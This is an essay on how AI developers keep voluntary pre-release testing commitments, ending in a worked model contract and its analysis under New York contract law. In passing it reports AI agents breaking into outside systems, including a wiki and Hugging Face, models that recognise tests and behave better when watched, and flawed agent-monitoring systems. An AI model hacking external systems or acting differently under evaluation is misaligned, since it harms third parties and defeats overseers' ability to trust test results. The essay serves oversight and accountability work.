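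AISI has no legal power to require developers to give it access to their models. For about two years, most large developers still gave government testers access before or shortly after release, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Fladgate. But on 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved partners without first giving it to AISI.

The Financial Times found that Anthropic had not given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable organisations in the United States did get access. It was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to the newspaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relayed these findings without verifying them independently, but AISI later confirmed the main point in a public letter, saying that Anthropic had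 made clear that no organisation outside the US had access. AISI had good reason to want access, because in April it had found that the earlier Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, in three of ten attempts.

Fladgate attributes the news to Anthropic itself, but The Next Web found no public explanation from the company. The UK government did not criticise Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent", and the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth".

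Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name the others (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The public therefore cannot tell whether Mythos 5.1 ever reached the institute.

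Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic broke a promise. AISI has voluntary agreements with the major developers, but none of these reports quotes a term specifying which models a developer must hand over, or when. Anthropic may have promised to hand over every major model, or to cooperate when it could. If a government request led to the decision, Anthropic may have had an excuse either way. UK officials suspected that the company was going along with the Trump administration, but the reported request became public only after Mythos 5.1 was released, and nobody has publicly linked it to Anthropic's decision.

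After months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, when Mythos 5.1 was already in use. Testing an older model can reveal weaknesses that its successor shares, but not what the new version has gained.

### Two attempts to score the companies

Five cases that made the news could give a distorted picture, because the press rarely covers a model card that arrives on time. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a more systematic study of eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 16 companies in 2023 and 2024. The commitments cover subjects such as outside testing, information sharing and the security of model weights (the files that contain a trained model).

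The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten. Membership may have helped, but the members are also large companies that publish a great deal, which raises scores under this method.

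Companies scored lowest on model weights, with eleven of the 16 scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%. Its results section gives 22.9%, which cannot be right if none of the other five companies scored above 66.7%, because the average would then be at most about 21%.

The scores for sharing information are the most relevant to North and South:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
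|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Shares information with other companies | 56.3% |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 43.8% |
| Shares information with government | 12.5% |

All 16 companies met the first indicator just by belonging to a consortium that a US government institute had set up. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last indicator, through their 2024 testing agreements with the same institute, now called CAISI. Wang and colleagues gave the point for signing and did not check what the two companies then delivered. North would have earned that point on the day it signed its agreement with South, whether or not it was later 12 days late.

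A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. With one exception, the companies had not promised to publish evidence of what they did, and some had good reasons not to, especially on security. Other scores are too generous. The commitment on watermarking has the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. The scoring also could not account for lateness.

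The main scorecard of 2026, the Future of Life Institute index, is more recent but measures promise-keeping less directly. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The indicators include outside testing before release and the Seoul commitments. But the experts graded companies against an absolute standard of safety and chose their own weights, so a company can do badly without having broken a promise, for example if it promised very little and did only that.

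### Whether publicity made companies deliver sooner

Google's model card appeared a week after the press reported that it was missing. The coverage may have prompted Google to publish it, but the card came out on the day Google moved the model from "experimental" to "preview", so the company may have planned that date all along. The parliamentarians' letter cannot have sped up the release of any of the documents, because they were all out by August. But the letter, signed by 60 parliamentarians, probably did lead Google to answer the question about AISI, which it had avoided in April. Google's answer was in its own favour.

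xAI took another three months after the reports of its missed date. Press criticism may have helped, but the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models also began to apply in August 2025, which is at least as good an explanation.

In early September, days before OpenAI notified Australia, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had attacked a German wiki. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after that report. Unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on anyone. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reported that the company conceded its disclosure practices needed to expand and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The wiki case is good evidence that publicity can force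 a company to confirm an incident. Publicity may also have prompted the Australian email, or OpenAI may have finished its review that week. The published timeline shows when the security team documented the breach, but not why the company wrote to Canberra when it did.

AISI's access to new models in October followed public criticism too, but Narayan credited conversations with the US government.

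To measure the effect of publicity, a researcher would need to compare these cases with similar broken promises that nobody publicised, and outsiders rarely learn of those. The Seoul frameworks come closest to a test. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) reported on how all sixteen signatories had followed through, so each faced some scrutiny. Ten months later, six still had no framework on METR's list.

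## Writing the duties and checking that they are met

Until now North and South had only a rough promise to share two versions of each model 30 days before release and to report findings within 20 days. Their lawyers now turn this promise into a contract that counts in working days. Each developer gives the other access to its release candidate 20 working days before release, and to the safeguards-off version for 10 of those days. The tester reports within 10 working days, and the developer answers serious findings in writing before releasing the model. The total period hardly changes, since 20 working days are about 28 calendar days, but the tester has about 14 calendar days to report instead of 20, and the developer gets two weeks to respond.

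However clearly the agreement is worded, South could suspect a breach but not prove it if only North knows whether it has complied. The two companies therefore appoint an auditor they both accept to inspect what they will not show each other.

| Clause | What North and South agree | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Every model with new weights that people outside the company can use, unless the auditor exempts a minor update | Signed quarterly list of releases, compared with public launches |
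| Start of the clock | Written notice of the release date, at least 30 working days ahead; previews and launches to selected customers count as releases | The dated notice and the launch itself |
| Length of access | 20 working days before release | Access logs kept by both companies |
| Versions | Release candidate throughout; safeguards-off version for the first 10 days | Fingerprints of both versions; a short acceptance test |
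| Budget and permissions | $500,000 of use, at the price of the developer's best public model; permission to run agents and read the model's written reasoning | Usage records and error messages |
| Findings | Within 10 working days of the day the tester can first run each version | Time-stamped report |
| Answers | A written answer to each serious finding before release | Dated letter signed by a named executive |
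| Incidents | Notice within 3 working days of learning that any model, released or not, has broken into an outside system | The notice, compared with the internal incident log |
| Confidentiality and publication | The tester may publish its conclusions after release; the developer may remove only listed kinds of information | A full copy and a list of removals, both with the auditor |

### Which model, which date and which version

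Almost none of the other clauses apply to a model that the first clause doesn't cover. Developers have escaped earlier promises by calling a release experimental, a minor update or a coding model, so North and South ignore labels and cover any model that outsiders can use. This clause is so broad that someone has to be able to grant exemptions, because developers change their models often and a small correction doesn't need four weeks of testing. The auditor is the least bad choice, since North could exempt all its own models and South could refuse exemptions to delay a rival's product.

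The 20-day duty does not cover a model that North uses only internally, since there is no release date to count back from. Testing on fixed calendar dates would cover it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window from 16 February to 16 March. METR used each company's most capable internal models, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). North and South could copy this by testing each other's best internal model every six months. However, METR doesn't sell a competing model, which presumably made the four companies more willing to take part.

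South learns from the notice of the release date which morning access is due. Without the notice, South would find out that access was late only when the model went on sale.

The contract must also specify which version of the system each test is run on. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, got early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system was built. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI later attacked the released system. OpenAI disclosed this order, but a company could truthfully describe such an exercise as "early access" even though the most demanding tests came after launch.

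South spends the first day or two on an acceptance test of the safeguards-off version, because removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, and a developer that wanted a reassuring result could damage them on purpose. South gives this version and the release candidate the same harmless chemistry and programming problems and expects similar scores. It then makes requests that the release candidate refuses and expects the safeguards-off version to comply. The contract also has to specify which ten days South gets. If North supplied the safeguards-off version only for the last ten days before the release, North would have no time to respond to South's report.

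### How much time and access testers have received

The best public figure on testing time comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology. OpenAI agreed to give it five working days with GPT-6 Astra before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days.

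The public knows about the missing day because SecureBio filled in the disclosure form that comes with AEF-1. Other testers may get better or worse terms. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. That is one informed person's estimate, and it fits the SecureBio case. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power, which lets them almost dictate terms. South is in a better position than SecureBio because North also wants access to South's models.

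North and South match AEF-1 on access but not on reporting. South has to report after 10 working days, half the time AEF-1 suggests, so that North can respond before launch. South can use the next 10 to test North's fixes and add late findings. CAISI, for example, first thought two weaknesses it had found in ChatGPT Agent were useless to attackers, but changed its mind after further analysis.

The length of a tester's access is also a poor measure of what the tester could see. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reported that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. They therefore spent most of the six days working with incomplete data. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's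 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material also forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

A contract can prevent some of this by listing the kinds of access. The Future of Life Institute (2026) praised draft EU rules for doing so. The AI Act mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means", which the draft spells out as model weights, the computers that run the model, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The institute argues that the list makes long legal fights less likely and that some dangers don't show up through an API.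 North would never give a competitor its weights, but it can list what South does get. OpenAI promised some of its assessors "the tools and compute needed" for independent testing. Under that wording, a tester that ran out of computing time halfway would have to argue about what it had needed, so North and South name a sum of money instead.

### Findings, answers and incidents

The quality of South's report is harder to check than its timing, and South could meet the deadline with a one-page report on easy tests. The contract should therefore require a description of each test, the version tested, the number of attempts and anything South planned but could not do. South must also be free to report that it reached no conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a version of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and declined to give any formal assessment, according to its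 *Scheming research*. If the contract allowed only "safe" or "unsafe", South would have to guess in a case like that.

North must answer serious findings, but it does not have to agree with them. North and South require the answer to describe what North changed or to give its reasons for changing nothing, because a clause that required only "a response" would let North write "noted". Letting the tester's opinion block a release would give a rival a veto over questions on which competent reviewers and developers disagree. For example, in its original May 2026 review, METR (2026) thought that Anthropic's risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from a model automating research was very low. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from a later set of models had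 been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

They also have to agree on what "serious" means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. An auditor would therefore struggle to decide whether a finding about deception was serious. It is simpler to let the tester mark findings as serious and limit how many it can mark. Ten would probably be enough. A tester with a commercial grudge could then burden North with at most ten letters.

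Once North fixes the model, the version it releases is no longer the one South tested. Restarting the 20 days after each fix would delay North by a month every time it acted on a finding, so it might prefer to dispute findings. But with no retest, the public would get an untested version. North and South agree to give South five working days to retest whatever changed, which fits within the original 20 days if North finishes its fix by day 15.

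The incident clause requires notice even when the facts are incomplete, because a company that investigates first can delay its warning for a long time, as OpenAI did with Australia. The auditor compares the date of the notice with North's internal log. This check will miss any break-in that North has failed to notice, because the log will not contain it. OpenAI found the Australian break-in only by going back over old records.

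### "Reasonable efforts" and "where feasible"

Suppose North's lawyers soften one sentence to read, "North will use reasonable efforts to provide a safeguards-off version where feasible." North then sends nothing and explains that its engineers were busy with a security problem.

Under the original wording, South needs to prove only that it could not run the safeguards-off version on the day it was due, which it can do with its own log. Under the softer wording, South has to prove either that North could have produced the version and made too little effort, or that North's excuse was false. North holds all the evidence for this, which consists of staff schedules, internal messages and records of how it used its computers. A court can enforce a promise of reasonable efforts and order a company to hand over documents, but probably long after the release. South would also need to show what a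 reasonable developer does in this situation, and evaluators told NPR that there are no standards for how they work with the companies they evaluate.

AI developers habitually qualify their commitments in this way. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate". OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws it finds in other companies' software, OpenAI says it will "generally seek to" follow the other company's procedure but may choose another at its discretion. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* sets a firm rule for outside researchers but only a target for OpenAI. Researchers must keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorises its release, which OpenAI "aims" to do within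 90 days.

These are public policies, not contracts with a rival, and flexible wording has legitimate uses. North cannot guarantee that a training run will go to plan, and an absolute deadline might tempt it to deliver a botched safeguards-off version on time. North and South therefore agree on a list of acceptable excuses. North may be late because of a security emergency or because a government forbids it to share the model. It must then tell South within two working days, show the auditor the evidence and name a new date. It is fair to make North prove its excuse because North has the documents.

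A promise about motives has the same weakness as a promise about effort. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility", security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. The rule is good but hard to check, because an embarrassing file may also contain trade secrets, and then nobody outside OpenAI could tell why the company had withheld it.

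### Logs, signatures, fingerprints and auditors

Access logs are the easiest check. North and South each record when South's account started working, what South asked and which requests failed, so North cannot alter the record unnoticed. The logs prove when access began and ended, but not that the right model answered South's requests.

A signed statement covers some of what the log leaves out. A named North executive signs to confirm that the quarterly list of releases is complete and that both versions come from the same model. People read a document more carefully when their name is on it, and a false statement is easier to pursue than a vague one. But an executive usually knows only what the staff have told them, so even an honest one can sign something false.

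Cryptographic hashes let the auditor check that the released version is the one that was tested. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same string, but changing even one number in the file produces a different one. North calculates hashes of the release candidate's weights, standing instructions and filter settings, and gives them to South and the auditor. After launch, the auditor visits North and recalculates the hashes from the files that serve the public. South cannot do this itself because it never holds the files.

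Developers often compress a model before launch to make it cheaper to run, which may barely affect its behaviour but changes its hash completely. North should therefore compress the model before South tests it, or let the auditor check the conversion. Matching files don't prove that North's computers use those files for every customer. The safeguards-off version has a different hash from the release candidate even when North is honest, so only the acceptance test and the signed statement connect the two.

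South can add a rough check by repeating some of its tests through the public API after launch. Suppose 5% of 400 jailbreak attempts worked on the release candidate. The standard error of the difference between two such runs is √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400), or about 1.5 percentage points, and statisticians usually look for a gap of about twice that, or about 3 points. South would therefore notice a rise to 15% but could not distinguish a rise to 7% from chance. Halving the standard error would take four times as many attempts.

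Repeated tests are also the only one of these checks that could reveal a change made months after launch. New weights would trigger a new round of testing, but looser filters on the same weights would not. A similar problem came up between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. OpenAI later told them it had patched every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

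An outside auditor can see both companies' files without being able to use them in a competing product, provided that the auditor is independent, which is hard to arrange in a field of a few dozen organisations. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, a consulting firm that also sells Anthropic's products to companies. Anthropic pays for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against evaluators having other significant business with the companies they examine. METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models, and says this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine.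 North and South should also require that the auditor sell nothing else to either of them.

The auditor's task also has to include checking compliance. Four organisations began assessing OpenAI in November, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none was there to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They look for dangerous behaviour in models, which is valuable, but they might not notice a missed deadline.

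### Embedded evaluators and the dispute over publication

An embedded evaluator who works inside North for months, with access similar to an employee's, might hear that a launch has moved forward or that a model is missing from the list. Ough (2026) reported in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give a team of embedded evaluators desks, access badges and the right to publish its key findings without editorial control. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access", and the company said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

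In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately been asking for much more control. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learnt to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

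Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI replied that it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

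The companies' replies contradict the Reuters report less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but a company that can remove any confidential fact doesn't need that power. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, but it had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. One source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, so the reported demands may have been a tough opening position.

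A week later Anthropic published better terms. Six METR employees got company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture stayed off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of its three tiers, including SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

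METR's first report under close access shows that a developer can withhold important evidence through redaction even without a veto. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other AI developers. Its right to redact any non-public information from this assessment sounds much broader than the narrow categories it had announced, though separate terms may have applied. Readers therefore have to trust METR about the reasons for its conclusions.

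They at least know that the evidence is missing. After the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, the company received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose what OpenAI had removed, though they expected more openness in future. In 2025, METR had evaluated GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed the report, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Evaluators had to negotiate for even the modest right to announce redactions.

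OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In Apollo's part, which is the most detailed, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects the conclusion. Transluce has about six weeks and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

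Many safety researchers said that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it hasn't approved in advance. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provide for dispute resolution and conflict-of-interest disclosures. The critics are right that the programme falls short of the promise, since employees don't normally need approval to talk to colleagues. By 4 December, Nightingale researchers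 were warning that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

North would not let South's engineers move freely around its offices, so any embedded evaluator would have to come from the auditor. For South's own reports, the contract copies METR's best terms and tightens them. North may remove customer data, details of the model's design, and instructions that would help an attacker. South may disclose that North removed something and whether South's conclusions depended on it. If they disagree, the auditor compares the two versions and decides within five working days.

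North's fear of leaks is reasonable even with an honest tester. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. South should have to report break-ins to North as quickly as North reports incidents to South.

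### Protected reports from staff

If North weakened the safeguards-off version on purpose, perhaps only a few of its engineers would know. The contract therefore lets employees of both companies speak to the auditor in private and forbids either company from punishing them for it. METR proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews. In an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, evaluators ask for protection from retaliation.

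Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is much more restrictive. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but OpenAI also learns from a request for confirmation that someone has been talking to Apollo.

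Employees have reason to be careful. OpenAI recently fired three people who worked on safety, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz thinks the firings could discourage others whether or not OpenAI was justified, and that seems right. A promise not to retaliate is also hard to enforce, because a company can usually find another reason to dismiss someone. It is best for the auditor to treat staff reports as leads and check them against the files.

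### Models that behave differently under test

Every check so far concerns what people at North do, but a model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with a customer. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned, in a statement that NPR quoted, that models now recognise their situation so well that it is getting harder to find out how they act when they think nobody is watching. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo also found that models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. The fingerprints would still match, because the same weights can produce good behaviour in a test and bad behaviour afterwards.

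Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more reassuring. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. This makes it less likely that a model would patiently deceive its testers, though it could still behave better whenever a prompt looks artificial. Mallen also warned that test results provide little information about situations unlike the ones tested.

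The contract can help by giving South access to the reasoning a model writes out before answering, as well as to its answers, because the reasoning may show that the model suspects it is being tested. METR had full access to GPT-5's reasoning and could assess its risks more confidently than usual as a result. Records of how a model behaved during ordinary work inside the company would be better still, because nobody designed that work as a test. Apollo will examine internal use at OpenAI. North is unlikely to show a competitor its employees' daily work, so the auditor would have to read those records and give South a summary. Without that summary, South might not know how the model treats customers, even if North delivered both versions on time and answered every finding.

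## Judging late or partial performance and allowing time to cure it

North tells South its release date on time. It then opens access to the release candidate 8 working days before that date instead of the promised 20, and it never supplies the safeguards-off version. South can prove both failures from its access log. It now has to work out whether it may stop performing its own obligations under the contract and whether North still has time to cure the failures.

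Every unexcused failure by North to perform on time is a breach, and South can claim compensation for any loss it can prove. If the breach is material, South can also suspend its own duties, and if North leaves the breach uncured for too long, South can end those duties. The details differ between countries and US states. This example assumes that North and South chose New York law. New York judges decided two of the cases that matter most here.

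### How judges grade a breach

In 1914 the builders Jacob & Youngs finished a country house for George Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. The contract required wrought-iron pipe from one manufacturer, Reading. A subcontractor carelessly installed pipe from other factories, and by the time anyone noticed, most of it was inside the walls. Kent's architect told the builders to redo the work, and Kent did not pay the last $3,483.46.

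Judge Cardozo (1921) ruled for the builders in *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent*. The other pipe was apparently just as good, and replacing it would have meant demolishing parts of the house for almost no benefit. The builders had fallen short only in a trivial and innocent way, which lawyers call substantial performance. They could therefore collect the price, less the difference in value between the two kinds of pipe, which was little or nothing. Three of the seven judges dissented. They thought Kent was entitled to the pipe he had ordered even if he wanted it on a whim, and they noted that only about two-fifths of the installed pipe was shown to be Reading pipe.

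North gave South 8 of 20 days, which is also two-fifths, but the case would not help North much. The wrong pipe carried water as well as the right pipe would have, whereas testing after launch cannot replace testing before it. Cardozo also had no sympathy for anyone who broke a contract on purpose, and he denied builders any general licence to install whatever they considered "just as good". North therefore could not send South its own internal test results in place of a safeguards-off version.

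Judges now often grade a breach with the help of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute. Section 241, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach*, contains five considerations:

- how much of the benefit it reasonably expected the injured party will lose;
- how well compensation can make up for that loss;
- how much the party in breach would forfeit if the other side stopped performing;
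- how likely the party in breach is to cure the failure;
- how far it acted in good faith.

The New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction lists the same five factors. None of them is decisive, and no formula combines them. In one of the Restatement's invented examples, a seller ships only 240 of 300 crates of onions because the government has requisitioned space on the only ship. The failure is material even though the seller shipped 80% of the onions. In another, a builder finishes a supermarket but, angry about an unrelated dispute, refuses to build a cover that another builder would supply for $300. He acted in bad faith, but the breach is not material and the owner still owes him the unpaid $40,000, less damages. This result is more lenient toward the builder than Cardozo's view of deliberate breaches.

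This imprecise test is risky for South. If South decides that North's breach is material and stops performing, and a court later disagrees, South becomes the party in breach. The judges in *Walker & Co. v. Harrison*, published by Chicago-Kent College of Law, called that decision "fraught with peril" for this reason. South would be wise to take the least drastic step that protects it, at least until someone neutral has reviewed the facts.

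### North's two failures, separately and together

North opened access only 8 working days before the release, so South has lost most of what it bargained for. South's report is due 10 working days after it can first run the model, which should have left North another 10 to respond before the release. The report is now due two working days after the release. If South hurried, it would have to drop its slower tests, and North would still have almost no time to respond.

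Compensation would not make up for this, because South has lost information and safety, which it would struggle to price. Under the Restatement, difficulty in proving a loss is a reason to treat a breach as material. North would forfeit little because, unlike a builder whose house stands on the customer's land, it keeps its model whatever South does. South doesn't yet have the facts to judge whether North will cure the failure or whether it acted in good faith. On balance, a court would probably find the delay material. A two-day delay would be different, because South could still report in time for North to respond.

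The missing safeguards-off version is an easier case because North has not performed this duty at all, South cannot make the version itself, and nobody else can supply it.

North might reply that it deserves credit for delivering one of the two versions. Section 240 of the Restatement, reprinted by Open Casebook, covers contracts that divide into matching pairs of performances. If a motel owner orders ten roadside signs and the contractor puts up only eight, the contractor can collect the agreed price for those eight, provided they advertise the motel almost as well without the other two. But if the signs form a series that begins "10 more miles to B's place", the missing signs spoil the effect, and the contractor can collect nothing for the eight under the contract.

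The two versions of North's model are somewhere in between. South can learn from the release candidate alone how the model treats ordinary users, but it needs to compare the two versions to find out how much of the model's good behaviour depends on filters that an attacker could defeat. North and South can avoid the argument by agreeing in advance to exchange a release candidate for a release candidate and a safeguards-off version for a safeguards-off version. South could then withhold its own next safeguards-off version with little fear of overreacting. Under that agreement, North would have had a good claim to South's next release candidate if it had delivered its own on time.

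Together, the two failures are almost certainly a material breach of this round of testing, but they are probably not yet grounds for ending an agreement meant to last for years. When goods are sold by instalment, a buyer can treat one bad delivery as a breach of the whole contract only if it substantially reduces the value of the whole contract. By that standard, South can suspend its next delivery to North but should not end the agreement after one bad round.

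If South suspends some of its duties, it should still keep testing North's model, because stopping would leave the public with even less protection. South can instead put pressure on North by withholding its own next model, which doesn't reduce that protection. The duties to keep information confidential and to warn of break-ins protect outsiders as well as the parties, so the contract should require both companies to keep performing them during any dispute.

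### When a missed date ends the other side's duties

A material breach normally suspends the injured party's duties first and ends them only when it is too late to cure. Section 242 of the Restatement covers when that point is reached, and the examples in Open Casebook show that the answer depends heavily on the subject of the contract. A buyer of listed shares can end the contract if the seller delivers a day late without explanation, because share prices move quickly, but a buyer of land normally has to accept a deed that arrives a day late. In a third example, a seller of iron makes the fourth of five monthly deliveries twelve days late and blames labour troubles. The Restatement says only that the outcome depends on the circumstances.

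North was also twelve days late, though in working days. Unlike the iron contract, its contract has a natural end point, the model's release. Before the release, South loses a day of testing for each day of delay. After it, North can no longer provide the pre-deployment testing it promised, however cooperative it becomes. South's remaining duties for that round should therefore end, at the latest, when North releases the model.

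Lawyers often write that "time is of the essence" to make a deadline strict, but the phrase alone may not be enough. Under the Restatement, a buyer whose printed-form contract contains it still cannot refuse a deed that is one day late, unless something else shows that the date mattered. Making the deadline a condition works better, because a condition is an event that must happen before a party owes its performance, and judges do not ask whether missing it was material. If a contract to hire a ship is "on condition that" the ship reaches New York by 1 March, the customer can refuse a ship that arrives on 2 March.

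North and South could write: "South owes North access to its next model only on condition that North has opened both versions at least 20 working days before release." They should also keep North's promise to open access, because a condition alone creates no duty. Without the promise, North could skip the testing and lose nothing except access to South's next model. They should also allow a grace period of two working days. Otherwise North could lose that access because a password failed on the first morning, and each company would be tempted to look for trivial faults whenever the agreement became inconvenient.

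### What the law of sales offers as a model

The Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted with small variations, has more precise rules on cure. These rules apply to sales of goods, and temporary API access to a model is probably not one, so they would bind North and South only if the contract copied them or a judge applied them by analogy.

A buyer of goods can reject a delivery that fails in any respect, but the seller may then be able to cure the failure. Under section 2-508, as given in the New York State Senate's *Cure by Seller of Improper Tender or Delivery; Replacement*, the seller can notify the buyer and make a correct delivery if the delivery date has not yet passed. After that date, the seller gets a further reasonable time only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer would accept what it sent.

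If North had supplied a safeguards-off version five days early and it had failed South's acceptance test, North could have replaced it by the due date. If North had supplied the same faulty version on the last day, honestly believing it worked, it could have claimed a little more time. But North supplied nothing, so it could not have believed South would be satisfied. The distinction is worth copying because it gives North a reason to deliver early and make a real attempt.

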